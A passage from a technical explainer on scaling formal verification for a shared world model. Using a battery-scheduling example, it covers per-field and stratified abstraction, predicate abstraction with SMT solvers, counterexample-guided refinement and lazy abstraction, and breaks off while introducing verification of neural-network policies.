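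The per-field method loses its advantage when rules match on many fields. Li and colleagues rewrote a growing number of Purdue's access-control rules to match all five fields against random values. The per-field count rose steadily with the number of rewritten rules, while the original tool's count fell sharply once every rule matched all five fields. A rule on one field covers a slab of the whole space, and slabs in different fields always intersect. A rule on all five fields covers a small box, and randomly placed small boxes seldom overlap. So a party with one simple demand about one variable can enlarge a shared model more than a party with a long, specific demand.

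It is uncertain how well the remedy would work for a world model. A packet's fields mostly stay the same as it crosses a network, whereas the battery's pending order changes its charge. Some networks do rewrite headers, and on the Purdue data the per-field version handled 2,000 address-rewriting rules, while the original ran out of memory after 80. But these rules replace one value with another and do not make one field depend on another hour after hour. If the variables become closely linked, the upper diagram can grow very large.

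*EPVerifier* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) stores the set of packets that cross each link instead of using global classes. In the paper's example, three new rules split one global class into seven, although each rule changes the traffic on only one or two links. However, the verifier has to intersect the sets of different links whenever it checks a path. The approach helps when many rules change at once. On a synthetic network with 40,770 links, the tool processed a million insertions and then a million deletions in 26 seconds, compared with 801 seconds for the best earlier tool and about four hours for a reimplementation of APKeep. On two small networks with 10,000 changes at a time, it was no faster than the best earlier tool.

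### Starting with coarse groups

A verifier can also keep the whole vocabulary and check only some of its combinations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this in IAM Access Analyzer, which shows customers who can reach their data. An access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests based on fields such as the sender's account, network and organisation. The service cannot check every possible request individually, because there are 10¹² possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses.

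The service takes its predicates from the constants in the policy. Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The network can be A, B or another one, and the organisation can be 1, 2 or another one, which makes nine combinations. The policy allows five of them, and listing each as a separate finding makes the list longer than it needs to be. Each additional field multiplies the number of combinations.

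*Stratified predicate abstraction* starts from the coarsest description and refines it only where necessary. For each description, the algorithm asks an automated solver whether the policy allows some request that fits this description and none of the more specific ones below it. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, the algorithm makes it more specific, one field at a time. In the example it goes as follows:

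1. "Any network, any organisation" fails, because the policy allows nothing from an unnamed network and an unnamed organisation.
2. "Network A, any organisation" becomes a finding, because the policy allows requests from network A even when the organisation is unnamed. "Organisation 2, any network" becomes a finding in the same way.
3. "Network B, any organisation" and "organisation 1, any network" fail, because more specific descriptions cover everything that the policy allows in them.
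4. Of the four combinations of a named network with a named organisation, the two findings already cover three. The algorithm asks only about network B with organisation 1, which becomes the third finding.

This takes six queries and gives three findings. The findings are sound in the same sense as an abstraction, because they cover every request that the policy allows. They may also cover a few requests that it denies. For example, "Organisation 2, any network" includes requests from network B.

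AWS tested the algorithm on 1,387 randomly selected policies that customers were using. Only 165 had ten or more possible findings, so for most customers the number was already small. Among those 165, the median policy needed queries for 22% of the possible findings. For 64% of the 165 policies, the final list contained at most a fifth of the possible number. The time per finding was below 430 milliseconds for all but one policy, which needed about 2.3 seconds. But for 15% of the policies, the algorithm had to go through every possible finding, so starting coarse does not improve the worst case.

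An access policy grants or denies each request in one step, so the algorithm never has to follow a system from one state to the next. A world model also needs transitions between its groups, and finding them takes many more solver queries.

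## Predicate abstraction: computing the smaller model

So far, the battery's abstractions came from working out by hand, from its rules, which groups of states can lead to which. *Predicate abstraction* automates this without listing the model's concrete states, which may be infinitely many. It groups states by the truth values of a chosen set of predicates and computes the transitions between groups from formulas that describe the model. The method goes back to Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997), which used a theorem prover for the computation. Most verifiers now use an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

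Predicate abstraction takes a formula for one step of the world model, a formula for the policy and a list of predicates. It produces a graph of abstract states and transitions, which an ordinary model checker can search.

### One hour of the battery as a formula

Let c, h, l and o be the charge, hour, load and pending order, and let c′, h′, l′ and o′ be their values an hour later. The formula T for one hour requires all of the following:

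- c′ = min(c + 10, 100) if o is charge, c′ = max(c − 10, 0) if o is discharge, and c′ = c if o is none;
- h′ = h + 1, or 0 if h = 23;
- l′ is between 0 and 100 and differs from l by at most 10;
- if o′ is charge, then h′ ≥ 22 or h′ ≤ 5, and also c′ ≤ 80 and l ≤ 70;
- if o′ is discharge, then 6 ≤ h′ ≤ 21 and c′ ≥ 50.

The last two lines are the policy. If a neural network chose the orders, those lines would have to describe the network's arithmetic, which would make the solver's problem much harder.

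The hospital's proof needs the predicates c ≥ 40, c ≥ 50 and o = discharge. They have eight combinations of answers, of which six are possible: three bands of charge, each with or without a discharge pending. To decide whether the abstraction has a transition from group A to group B, the verifier gives the solver a formula with three parts: the current state is in A, T holds, and the next state is in B. If A is "charge 50 or more, discharge pending" and B is "charge 40 to 49, discharge pending", the formula is

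c ≥ 50 ∧ o = discharge ∧ T ∧ c′ ≥ 40 ∧ c′ < 50 ∧ o′ = discharge.

The solver finds it unsatisfiable, because T allows o′ = discharge only if c′ ≥ 50. The abstraction therefore has no transition from A to B. If the last condition changes to o′ ≠ discharge, the formula becomes satisfiable. In one solution, the battery is at charge 50 at hour 10, with load 50 and a discharge pending. An hour later it is at charge 40, with the same load and no order. One solution is enough for the abstraction to have the corresponding transition.

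Starting from the group that contains the starting states, the verifier needs to ask only about groups it has already reached.

| From | To |
|---|---|
| 50 or more, no discharge pending (start) | 50 or more, with or without a discharge pending |
| 50 or more, discharge pending | 50 or more, with or without a discharge pending; 40 to 49, no discharge pending |
| 40 to 49, no discharge pending | 50 or more, with or without a discharge pending; 40 to 49, no discharge pending |

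This takes 18 queries (six possible targets for each of three groups), and eight of them are satisfiable. No group below 40 is reachable, so the hospital's constraint holds.

### The cost of the exact transitions

With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ abstract states and 4ⁿ ordered pairs of them. In *Experimenting with Predicate Abstraction*, Miraldo calls testing every pair the direct method. This method gives the most precise transitions possible for the chosen predicates. Each added independent predicate quadruples the number of queries. Twenty parties with one independent predicate each would need about 1.1 trillion queries, which would take about 35 years at a millisecond each.

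Most of these queries are irrelevant to any given party. The hospital's proof doesn't depend on the load, but once the grid company adds the predicate "load exceeds 80" to a shared model, the verifier must check the hospital's transitions separately for high and low load.

In practice, many combinations are impossible or unreachable. The battery has 36 groups, for example, which makes 1,296 pairs instead of 4,096. Miraldo also tests each target combination by itself before pairing it with any source. If no step of the program can produce that target, this one query replaces the 2ⁿ queries needed to pair it with every source.

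### One predicate at a time

Graf and Saidi's procedure works from the model's rules instead of testing pairs. Each rule has a condition under which it applies and an update of the variables. For each abstract state it reaches and each rule, the procedure tries to prove that the rule never applies there. For each predicate, it then tries to prove that the rule always leaves the predicate true, or that it always leaves it false. If it can prove neither, it allows both values.

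With p rules and n predicates, an abstract state needs at most 2pn + 1 proofs. In the worst case, the procedure reaches nearly all 2ⁿ abstract states. For twenty predicates and one rule, that is about 43 million proofs, or twelve hours at a millisecond each. If a proof attempt fails only because the prover is too weak, the procedure allows a value that cannot occur, so the result is less precise but still sound.

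Graf and Saidi tested the procedure on a protocol developed by Philips, which sends packets of messages over an unreliable channel and gives up after a fixed number of attempts. The packets could have any length and the limit on attempts could be any number, so the model had infinitely many states. From 19 predicates, the procedure built a graph with 475 abstract states and 685 transitions, although 19 predicates have 524,288 combinations of truth values. This took five hours on a workstation of the time, or about 38 seconds per state. People had only to choose the predicates, whereas earlier proofs of the protocol had required them to supply strong intermediate statements.

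Graf and Saidi took the 19 predicates from the conditions of the protocol's rules, which they consider essential. The hospital's threshold of 50 is a condition of the same type. On a simpler protocol, they found that adding the requirement's own predicates to those from the rules gave no extra precision, but one predicate about the contents of the message channel was enough.

The procedure also reuses earlier proofs. A proof that holds for a group of states still holds for every part of that group, so when a party joins late with a new predicate, the verifier keeps the proofs that succeeded and repeats only those that failed. It must still prove how the new predicate changes.

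### Lost correlations

Updating each predicate separately is an example of *Cartesian abstraction*, which *Boolean and Cartesian Abstraction for Model Checking C Programs* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2001) defines precisely. It represents a set of combinations by recording whether each predicate can be true, false or either. The represented set includes every combination of those values, even any that never occur together.

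This produces a false alarm for the hospital. Suppose the charge is 50 or more and a discharge is pending. An hour later, two of the predicates can have these values:

| | Discharge pending | No discharge pending |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 50 or more | possible | possible |
| Charge 40 to 49 | impossible | possible |

Each predicate can be true or false, so Cartesian abstraction allows all four combinations. The combination it adds is a battery at 40 to 49 with a discharge pending, which caused the hospital's first false alarm. The direct method excludes that combination, so it proves the constraint from the same three predicates.

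One remedy is to divide the step into cases. If the policy issues a discharge order, the charge is 50 or more. If it doesn't, no discharge is pending. Updating the predicates in each case without merging the two results gives exactly the three possible combinations. Graf and Saidi's procedure does this automatically if the modeller writes the cases as separate rules. The drawback is that a policy with many branches has many cases.

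Another remedy is to add a predicate that expresses the correlation, here "the charge is at least 50 or no discharge is pending". The policy guarantees this after every hour. This predicate and "the charge is at least 40" are both true at the start, and if both are true in one hour, both are true in the next. The two predicates therefore prove the hospital's constraint with a single reachable abstract state and no loss from Cartesian abstraction. Finding such a predicate is the difficult part, and is usually done by refinement.

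Ball and colleagues show that keeping cases separate, and splitting "either" into true and false cases where necessary, removes every loss except where the abstract step itself has several possible outcomes. They note that a single step of a C program has one outcome, though it may have several after abstraction. In a world model such as the battery's, a step often has several outcomes even before abstraction.

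### From C programs to Boolean programs

The best-known use of predicate abstraction is in SLAM, a Microsoft project for checking system software. *Automatic Predicate Abstraction of C Programs* (Ball, Majumdar and colleagues, 2001) describes its abstraction tool, which translates a C program into a *Boolean program*. The Boolean program has the same branches, loops and procedures but only yes-or-no variables, one for each predicate.

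SLAM cannot limit the work to reachable abstract states, because it translates a procedure before it knows which values other parts of the program will pass to it. Graf and Saidi's approach would therefore always need 2ⁿ × 2n prover calls for each statement. SLAM needs about that many only in the worst case, because it works backwards from each predicate. It finds what must be true before the statement runs for the predicate to be true afterwards, then searches for short combinations of the current predicates that guarantee this.

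For the battery, take the predicate "charge is at least 40" an hour from now:

1. "Charge is at least 50" guarantees it, so no longer combination containing this predicate needs a test.
2. "Charge is at least 40" does not guarantee it, since a discharge takes 40 to 30. "No discharge pending" does not either, since a charge of 20 may stay at 20.
3. "Charge is at least 40" and "no discharge pending" together guarantee it.

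Searching the same way for the opposite outcome shows that the predicate will be false if the charge is below 50 and a discharge is pending. In the remaining cases, where the charge is below 40 and no discharge is pending, the Boolean program sets the variable to unknown. Quick checks of which variables a statement changes also show that many predicates cannot affect the result, so a predicate about an unrelated variable adds few calls here.

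Ball, Podelski and Rajamani report that SLAM checked properties of a Windows serial port driver of a few thousand lines of C. Microsoft later shipped SLAM with its Windows driver development kit.

Checking the Boolean program once it is built can also take time exponential in the number of predicates. *Polymorphic Predicate Abstraction* (Ball, Millstein and Rajamani, 2001) reduces that number by replacing particular values with symbolic names, so that a few predicates have the same effect as many.

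### All combinations from one query

An SMT solver can also compute the exact result without a separate query for each pair. The verifier gives the solver the current group and T, links a yes-or-no variable to each predicate's next value, and has the solver list every combination these variables can take. Starting from charge 50 or more with a discharge pending, the solver finds the three combinations marked as possible in the table above and proves there are no others.

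The work therefore depends on the number of combinations that occur, which can be far below 2ⁿ but is exponential in the worst case. If the grid company adds the predicate "load exceeds 80", the three solutions become six, because the next load can be on either side of 80 in each.

### Abstracting less often

A verifier can also compute abstractions at fewer points. Older tools for C programs abstract after every operation, which *Software Model Checking via Large-Block Encoding* (Beyer, Cimatti and colleagues, 2009) calls single-block encoding. The paper's *large-block encoding* combines each loop-free part of the program into one formula and abstracts only at the end of that part. This needs far fewer abstractions, but each involves a more complicated formula.

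In the battery example, the point at which the verifier abstracts can matter a lot. Each hour, the battery carries out the pending order, and then the policy issues the next one. The 36 groups describe the system after the policy has issued its order. If the verifier instead abstracts between these two steps, and keeps everything from one abstraction to the next as an exact formula, the order is a variable inside the formula and never appears in an abstract state.

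For the hospital's constraint, the solver must show that a charge of at least 40 cannot fall below 40 during the next block. It can show this because the block includes the rule that a discharge requires a charge of at least 50, so the threshold of 50 does not have to be a predicate. The fire officer's constraint similarly needs only the predicate "the charge is at most 90". The residents' and the grid company's constraints need no predicates, because the policy checks the next hour and the load before it issues the order, all within a single block. All four parties can therefore share a model with three groups (charge below 40, 40 to 90, and above 90) instead of 36.

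This works so well because the battery's policy rechecks every relevant fact each hour. For a constraint on three consecutive hours of discharging, the abstract state would still need to include the monitor's count of those hours.

Beyer and colleagues compared the two encodings on 35 correct C programs and 24 versions with inserted faults, with a limit of 30 minutes per program. They also ran BLAST, a highly optimised older tool, in four configurations and counted the best result for each program.

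| Method | Correct programs solved | Time for those solved | Faulty programs solved | Time for those solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large blocks, exact abstraction | 35 | 2,265 s | 24 | 189 s |
| BLAST | 32 | 8,591 s | 24 | 2,296 s |
| Single blocks, Cartesian abstraction | 11 | 3,581 s | 10 | 5,747 s |

Eleven of the 35 correct programs were artificial and designed to cause an explosion under single-block encoding. The rest were five device drivers and 19 versions of SSH client and server software, each with its own safety property. Large-block encoding solved all 24 of these in 2,260 seconds, while BLAST solved 23 in 6,436 seconds. On one SSH client, single-block encoding produced a search tree with 122,678 nodes, compared with 36 for large-block encoding.

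The savings depend on combining large blocks with exact abstraction. Single blocks with exact abstraction solved only five of the artificial programs, because they needed too many slow abstraction computations. Large blocks with Cartesian abstraction solved none, because a block covers many paths at once and Cartesian abstraction drops the correlations between predicates that distinguish them.

Large blocks also worked with many predicates. One version of the SSH server needed 94 at a single point in the program, which allows about 2 × 10²⁸ combinations, yet the check took less than three minutes. In one driver, the tool used 168 predicates in total but an average of only four at each point. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to ordinary software. Independent demands on a physical system might be harder to check, because a program takes a limited number of paths while the battery's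 load can vary freely.

*Predicate Abstraction with Adjustable-Block Encoding* (Beyer, Keremoglu and Wendler, 2010) lets the user choose any block size, from one operation to blocks larger than those of large-block encoding. The tool keeps an exact formula for the path since the last abstraction. For a world model, this would allow a block of several hours, although the formula and the number of load patterns it covers would grow with every hour.

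### Keeping some variables exact

Some variables don't suit predicates. The residents' "it is night" required all 24 hours in an exact model, and describing the clock with predicates would take many queries only to produce the same 24 values. *Partial predicate abstraction* replaces some variables with predicates and keeps the others as they are.

*Heuristics for Selecting Predicates for Partial Predicate Abstraction* (Yavuz and Metcalf, 2018) illustrates the technique with two processes that take numbered tickets to use a shared resource. A variable z counts the processes using the resource and must never exceed 1. The abstraction replaces z with the predicates z = 1 and z < 1, but keeps the ticket numbers exact because their order determines which process goes next. When a process enters, z rises by one. If z was 1, both predicates become false. If z was below 1, either could be true, because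 the abstraction does not record whether z was 0 or −5.

In the battery example, the clock and the pending order could stay exact while predicates describe the charge and the load. The clock then needs no solver queries, since the next hour is always known. With three bands of charge, 24 hours, three possible orders and two bands of load, the model would have 3 × 24 × 3 × 2 = 432 abstract states. That is twelve times the 36 states of the combined vocabulary, but the larger model can be used to answer questions about exact times. If an exact variable has no upper limit, like the ticket numbers, the search may never finish, and the verifier has to over-approximate that variable in another way. The modeller must therefore also decide which variables to keep exact.

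### Where the method fails

A solver can reason only about formulas in the theories it supports. The solver that Beyer and colleagues used for large blocks treats numbers as fractions and handles linear arithmetic, in which variables may be added and multiplied by constants but not by each other. For functions outside this arithmetic, it assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Because 3 is both 2 × 1.5 and 2 × 1 + 1, the solver would allow an hour to be even and odd at once. A constraint that permits maintenance only in even-numbered hours would therefore need a solver with integer arithmetic.

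When a solver returns no answer, the verifier must include the transition. If this happens often, the abstraction allows almost every transition and the verifier can't prove anything with it. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani treat the solver as an oracle that always answers correctly. They consider this realistic for most practical purposes, although no such solver can exist in theory.

Physical systems often involve *nonlinear dynamics*, in which variables multiply each other. For example, a real battery loses energy in proportion to the square of the current. No algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies integer variables together. Algorithms exist for real variables, but they become very slow as the number of variables grows.

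A verifier can replace a product with linear bounds. For a current i between 0 and 10, i² always lies between 10i − 25 and 10i. The abstraction allows any value between these bounds, so it stays sound, but the bounds are 25 apart. Splitting the range of i at 5 and bounding each half separately reduces the gap to 6.25. The solver then has two cases for each product, or 1,024 combinations for ten products.

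Continuous motion needs an approximation earlier, because a system described by differential equations has no next state. The modeller must first choose a time step and compute a formula that covers every state the system could be in when the step ends. Suppose the modeller can establish only that a discharge removes between 8 and 12 units per hour. A battery at 50 could then fall to 38, and the checker would report a violation of the hospital's constraint. If the true figure is always 10, the alarm is false, but adding predicates cannot remove it, because the formula itself allows the fall. The modeller needs a tighter calculation or a more cautious policy. The formula must also cover the time between snapshots, since an hourly model would miss a charge that dips to 35 and recovers within the hour.

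## Counterexample-guided refinement: adding predicates only when a check fails

Predicate abstraction computes a smaller model from a list of predicates, but someone has to supply the list. The threshold of 50 in the hospital's proof came from reading the battery's policy by hand, which does not work for a policy with thousands of rules. A tool could include every condition it finds in the model, but many of them would be useless. For example, the battery's policy also tests whether the load is at most 70, which no party's proof needs. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, starts with few predicates and adds more only when a false alarm shows that some are missing.

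### The loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), give the full account of a method they had presented at a conference in 2000. It works as follows:

1. **Abstract.** Build a sound abstraction from the current predicates.
2. **Check.** Search the abstraction for a run that reaches a violating group. If there is none, the constraint holds on the original model and the loop stops.
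3. **Replay.** Otherwise the search returns a path of groups. Take the starting states in the first group, compute every state they can move to, keep those that lie in the second group, and continue along the path. If any states are left at the end, the violation is real and the loop stops.
4. **Refine.** If no states are left at some point, the counterexample is spurious. Split the last group that replay reached so that this path disappears, and return to step 1.

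The split has to separate the *dead-end* states from the *bad* states. Replay reaches the dead-end states, but they have no move to the next group on the path. The bad states have such a move, but replay doesn't reach them. The abstraction contains the false path only because both sets are in one group.

Kurshan's localization reduction (1994) had already used counterexamples in a similar way. It begins with the parts of a system closest to the requirement and adds variables when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. It either leaves a variable out or includes it completely, so the battery's charge would enter the model with all 101 values. The method of Clarke and colleagues can group those values into two or three bands.

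They compared their program with an existing model checker that already left out variables with no influence on the requirement. On a computer bus design with 15 requirements, the total time fell from 2,343 seconds to 546. On the largest of three industrial designs it fell from 617 seconds to 15, while two small designs gained almost nothing. They also tried a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), which neither of two existing tools could handle. Their program found a subtle error in it after three refinements.

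CEGAR has since become a standard part of software verification. *Decomposing Software Verification into Off-the-Shelf Components* (Beyer, Haltermann and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven tools from a recent verification competition that use it.

### The hospital's constraint

The hospital's own vocabulary contains one predicate, "charge is at least 40". Starting from that, the loop needs three rounds.

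| Round | Predicates | Path to a violation | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charge at least 40 | 40 or more → below 40 | No order is pending at the start, so the charge stays between 50 and 80 |
| 2 | also "a discharge is pending" | 40 or more, no discharge pending → 40 or more, discharge pending → below 40 | The charge is between 50 and 80 when the discharge is pending, and between 40 and 70 an hour later |
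| 3 | also "charge at least 50" | none | not needed |

The false path in round 1 is the familiar false alarm caused by states such as charge 45 with a discharge pending, which replay never reaches. The dead-end states are the starting states, which have no order pending, and the bad states have a discharge pending at a charge of 40 to 49. The predicate "a discharge is pending" separates the two groups.

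In round 2, replay gets one step further. The policy can order a discharge in the first hour, but only at a charge of 50 or more, so the charge is still at least 40 afterward. The bad states are still those at 40 to 49, and now only a predicate about the charge can separate them from the dead ends. Adding "charge at least 50" makes every violating group unreachable, which proves the constraint.

A tool might choose "charge at least 50" in round 1, since that also separates the starting states from the bad ones. It would then find a false path in which the charge falls from 50 or more to between 40 and 49, then below 40, and would have to add "a discharge is pending" to remove it. Either way, it ends with the same three predicates as the previous section.

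### Choosing where to split

There is usually more than one way to remove a false path, and some produce many more groups than others. In round 2, the group being split contains every state with a charge of at least 40 and a discharge pending. Some of these states are neither dead ends nor bad. For example, replay does not reach a battery at 95, and that battery cannot fall below 40 in one hour. Clarke and colleagues call such states irrelevant because they can go on either side of the split.

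Their program puts irrelevant states with the bad ones. In the battery example, the dead-end states all have charges of 50 to 80 and occur in the daytime, so the program separates those charges from all others, and day from night. This makes four pieces when two would be enough. It also leaves charges of 81 to 100 in the same piece as 40 to 49, which causes another false alarm. If the program instead put the irrelevant states with the dead ends, an option the article mentions, it would split the group only at 50.

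Neither rule is best in every case. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for all models. The difficulty comes from the irrelevant states, since without them a single coarsest split exists and a fast algorithm finds it. A practical tool will therefore sometimes draw boundaries that no proof needs, and in a shared model every party's check must handle them.

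### Where new predicates come from

SLAM works backwards from a predicate to a condition that guarantees it one step later. The least demanding such condition is the *weakest precondition*. For "charge at least 40 in an hour's time", the condition depends on the pending order:

- the charge is at least 50 if the order is to discharge;
- it is at least 40 if there is no order;
- it is at least 30 if the order is to charge.

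Every comparison in this list could become a predicate, but the hospital doesn't need the threshold of 30. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002) describe in *Lazy Abstraction* how BLAST, their tool for C programs, discards such comparisons. It computes weakest preconditions backwards along the false path until they contradict what the forward search had established about the state at that point. A theorem prover then proves the contradiction, and BLAST keeps only the predicates that appear in the proof.

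Another source is the *Craig interpolant*. Cutting the false path at some point gives two formulas, A for everything before the cut and B for everything after it. A and B contradict each other because the path is impossible. An interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only variables that occur in both. It states a fact, established by the earlier part of the path, that makes the later part impossible.

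In the hospital's round 2, we can place the cut where the discharge is pending. Under A, the battery started between 50 and 80, its charge has not changed, and the policy ordered a discharge. Under B, losing 10 brings the charge below 40, so the charge must now be below 50. "Charge at least 50" is an interpolant because it follows from A and contradicts B. "Charge between 50 and 80" is also an interpolant, but it would add a boundary at 80 that the hospital doesn't need.

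Beyer, Haltermann and colleagues show that the choice of method for finding predicates can decide whether a proof is practical. One of their example programs adds 2 to a number repeatedly and must never end with an odd result. Interpolation lists the possible values one by one, while another method, Newton refinement, finds a single predicate, that the number is even. On a similar program that starts from 1 and adds even numbers, interpolation finds the predicate "the number is odd", while Newton refinement produces a longer equivalent formula that slows the verifier down. They regard these methods as heuristics that only experiments can compare.

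### When the loop does not stop

The loop always ends on a finite model because each refinement splits at least one group, and no group can have fewer than one state. This is a weak guarantee, since in the worst case the loop would split the battery's model into all 734,472 concrete states.

On an infinite model the loop may run forever, even if a simple proof exists. Suppose the neighbourhood also lends energy to the next district. The lender keeps a count, a, of the units owed, and the borrower keeps its own count, b. Both counts start at 0 and have no upper limit. A loan adds one to both and a repayment subtracts one from both. An auditor requires that b is 0 whenever a is 0.

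With the predicates a = 0 and b = 0, the abstraction allows one loan followed by one repayment to end with a = 0 and b above 0. Replaying this path shows that both counts return to 0, and the weakest precondition gives the new predicates a = 1 and b = 1. The next false path has two loans and two repayments and leads to a = 2 and b = 2, and the pattern continues without end. The predicate a = b alone would have been enough, because every loan and repayment preserves it. If the contract capped the debt at 1,000 units, refinement would end, but it might take about a thousand rounds.

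Each refinement removes only one path. *Path Invariants* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2007) proposes treating the false alarm as a small program that may contain loops. In the example, this program would be "any number of loans, then any number of repayments". A statement that holds throughout the small program, such as a = b, removes all of its paths at once.

Another approach restricts the predicates a tool may try. A refinement scheme is *complete* if it eventually finds suitable predicates whenever its language contains them. A scheme can achieve this by searching a finite set of predicates and enlarging the set only when nothing in it rules out the false path. It would then have to try a = b before moving on to ever larger constants. According to *Relaxed Stratification*, existing complete methods are slow because they must decide exactly whether the current set contains a proof.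 The paper relaxes this requirement and keeps completeness.

Even a complete scheme may search forever if no finite set of predicates is enough. Henzinger and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a sufficient finite set exists, even for machines with only two counters.

### The cost to other parties

The fire officer's constraint goes through the same steps as the hospital's. To remove the false alarm at charge 85, the loop adds the predicates "the order is to charge" and "charge at most 80". The residents' and the grid company's constraints pass without refinement because the policy checks the next hour and the load whenever it issues an order.

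The four parties' combined vocabulary already contains both predicates about orders. Refinement therefore adds only the thresholds of 50 and 80, which divide the charge into five bands instead of three. The shared model grows from 36 groups to 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60.

The final model can exceed the size implied by the parties' constraints by much more than this. If ten parties each set a limit on a different variable, the initial model has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. If every proof then needs one more threshold on its variable, the model grows to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, about 58 times as many.

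The hospital's threshold does not benefit the residents, but in a shared model it increases the number of solver queries needed to check their constraints. Suppose the verifier tests each reachable group against every possible target group. With only the residents' two predicates, there are three reachable groups and four targets, which makes 12 queries. In the shared model, 18 groups are reachable both before and after refinement, but the number of targets grows from 36 to 60, so the number of queries rises from 18 × 36 = 648 to 18 × 60 = 1,080.

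A good order of checks can reduce this work. A proof on a coarse abstraction stays valid when the abstraction is refined, because it is a proof about the original model. The verifier can therefore check the residents' and the grid company's constraints while the model has 36 groups, and need not check them again for that policy. If it starts with the hospital's and the fire officer's constraints, it has to check the other two on the larger model. But if the developers change the policy, all four proofs may fail, and the verifier has to check the constraints again, starting with the 36 groups or reusing the 60.

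Starting with more predicates can reduce the number of refinement rounds. The initial abstraction in Clarke and colleagues' 2003 article includes the conditions that control how the system changes as well as those in the requirement. For the battery, that means the thresholds of 50 and 80 on the charge and 70 on the load, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 groups. All four constraints pass on this model without refinement, but a third of its groups exist only because of a load threshold that no proof uses.

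Yavuz and Metcalf warn that the loop can add so many predicates that it exhausts a computer's resources before reaching an answer. When a false alarm suggests several new predicates, their tool makes a separate extended set for each one instead of adding them all, and tries the smallest sets first. They got conclusive answers more often this way than by adding every predicate at once, although the tool may have to try many sets.

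### Keeping a predicate only where it is needed

The basic loop uses every predicate everywhere and rebuilds the whole abstraction after each refinement. *Lazy abstraction*, which Henzinger and colleagues introduced in 2002, avoids both. It builds a tree of the abstract states that the program can reach. When it finds a false path, it identifies the *pivot*, the last point from which the rest of the path is impossible. It adds the new predicate from the pivot onwards and rebuilds only that part of the tree. The search also stops at a node if all its states are included in a node it has explored.

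The paper's main example is a short C function that must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. The function either goes straight to a main loop or runs a preliminary loop first. In the main loop, the lock is held at the exit only if two counters, `old` and `new`, are equal. In the preliminary loop, the variable `got_lock` records whether the function has acquired the lock.

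BLAST starts with two predicates about the lock and finds a false path through the main loop. It adds "`new` equals `old`" there, and later adds "`got_lock` is 0" in the preliminary loop. When the search leaves the preliminary loop, it reaches states it has already covered, so it does not analyse the main loop again. The proof uses four predicates in total and at most three at any point.

Henzinger and colleagues also ran BLAST on five drivers, one of them simplified.

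| Program | Lines of code | Predicates in total | Predicates active at one point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock example | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.14 s |
| Small driver from an earlier paper | 95 | 3 | 3 | 0.08 s |
| Simplified serial driver | 370 | 28 | 18 | 4.42 s |
| Mouse driver | 400 | 3 | 3 | 0.74 s |
| Linux block driver | 1,281 | 9 | 7 | 5.82 s |
| Windows floppy driver | 6,473 | 5 | 5 | 2.05 s |

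Three of the programs show no gap. The serial driver has the largest gap because the property it must satisfy has two separate branches that need different predicates. Having ten fewer predicates at a point reduces the possible combinations there by a factor of 1,024. The gap was much wider for the driver with 168 predicates in the later large-block experiments.

BLAST found its predicates from proofs, but it could track more of them at a given point than it needed there. *Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) sets a stricter standard, parsimony. At each program location, an abstraction should track only relationships between the current values of variables, and only those the proof requires. Interpolants suit this standard because each belongs to a particular cut in the path and can mention only the variables that matter on both sides of it.

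In a world model, which has no lines of code, a part of the state that always follows a known sequence can serve as the location. For the battery, that part can be whether it is day or night. A discharge can be pending only by day, so the hospital's threshold of 50 matters only then. An order to charge can be pending only at night, so the fire officer's threshold of 80 matters only then. With four bands of charge by day and four different bands at night, the shared model has 48 groups instead of 60, and all four proofs still succeed.

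The load also matters only at night, because the grid company objects only to charging. If the model drops the load by day, it has 12 groups for the day and 24 for the night, or 36 in total, as many as before refinement. Without the load, the model would have to count any daytime group with an order to charge as violating, but the policy never leads to such a group.

These savings depend on the parties' concerns arising at different times. If the battery could charge and discharge at any hour, both thresholds would be needed throughout, and lazy abstraction would keep all five bands.

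### Predicates from outside the loop

A verifier can also choose predicates before any false alarm, and Yavuz and Metcalf developed two heuristics for doing so. One tests each candidate predicate on the system itself, measuring how far it makes the abstraction allow moves that the original does not. The other verifies a smaller version of the system and reuses the predicates that worked. For example, a verifier checking a neighbourhood with ten identical batteries could start with the thresholds found for one.

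A language model could propose predicates in the same way. Since a loan always changes both districts' counts together, it might suggest a = b, which the loop would never find by itself. The verifier uses the solver to compute the transitions for the new predicate, as it does for any other, so a bad suggestion can waste computation but cannot lead to a proof of a false claim. For example, adding "the load is an even number" would double the shared model from 60 groups to 120 without helping any of the four parties.

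An *invariant* is a statement that holds in every reachable state. Before the verifier can assume a proposed invariant, the solver must also confirm that it is true at the start and that every possible step preserves it. If this check fails, the verifier can still use the statement as a predicate.

This protection does not cover the world model or the constraints. If a language model also wrote the formula for one hour of the battery's operation and left out sudden rises in load, the solver would accept the formula as given, and the proof for the grid company would be wrong about the real power line.

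## When the policy is a neural network

When a neural network chooses the battery's orders, the solver must reason about the whole network whenever it tests a transition. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduces a way to do this called *policy predicate abstraction*, which applies ordinary predicate abstraction to only the moves the network would choose.

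### What the solver has to answer

The networks take the state variables as inputs and score each action, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action. An ordinary query checks whether some state in group A has a permitted move into group B. With a neural network policy, the network must also score that move's action highest in the same state.

For the battery, suppose the verifier groups states just before the policy decides, as in the large-block example, so that three bands of charge are enough. The hospital's constraint holds if the network never orders a discharge at a charge of 40 to 49. The hour and the load can take any value, so this is a question about 10 × 24 × 101 = 24,240 inputs at once. The other parties need one question each:

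- for the fire officer, whether the network ever orders charging at 81 to 90;
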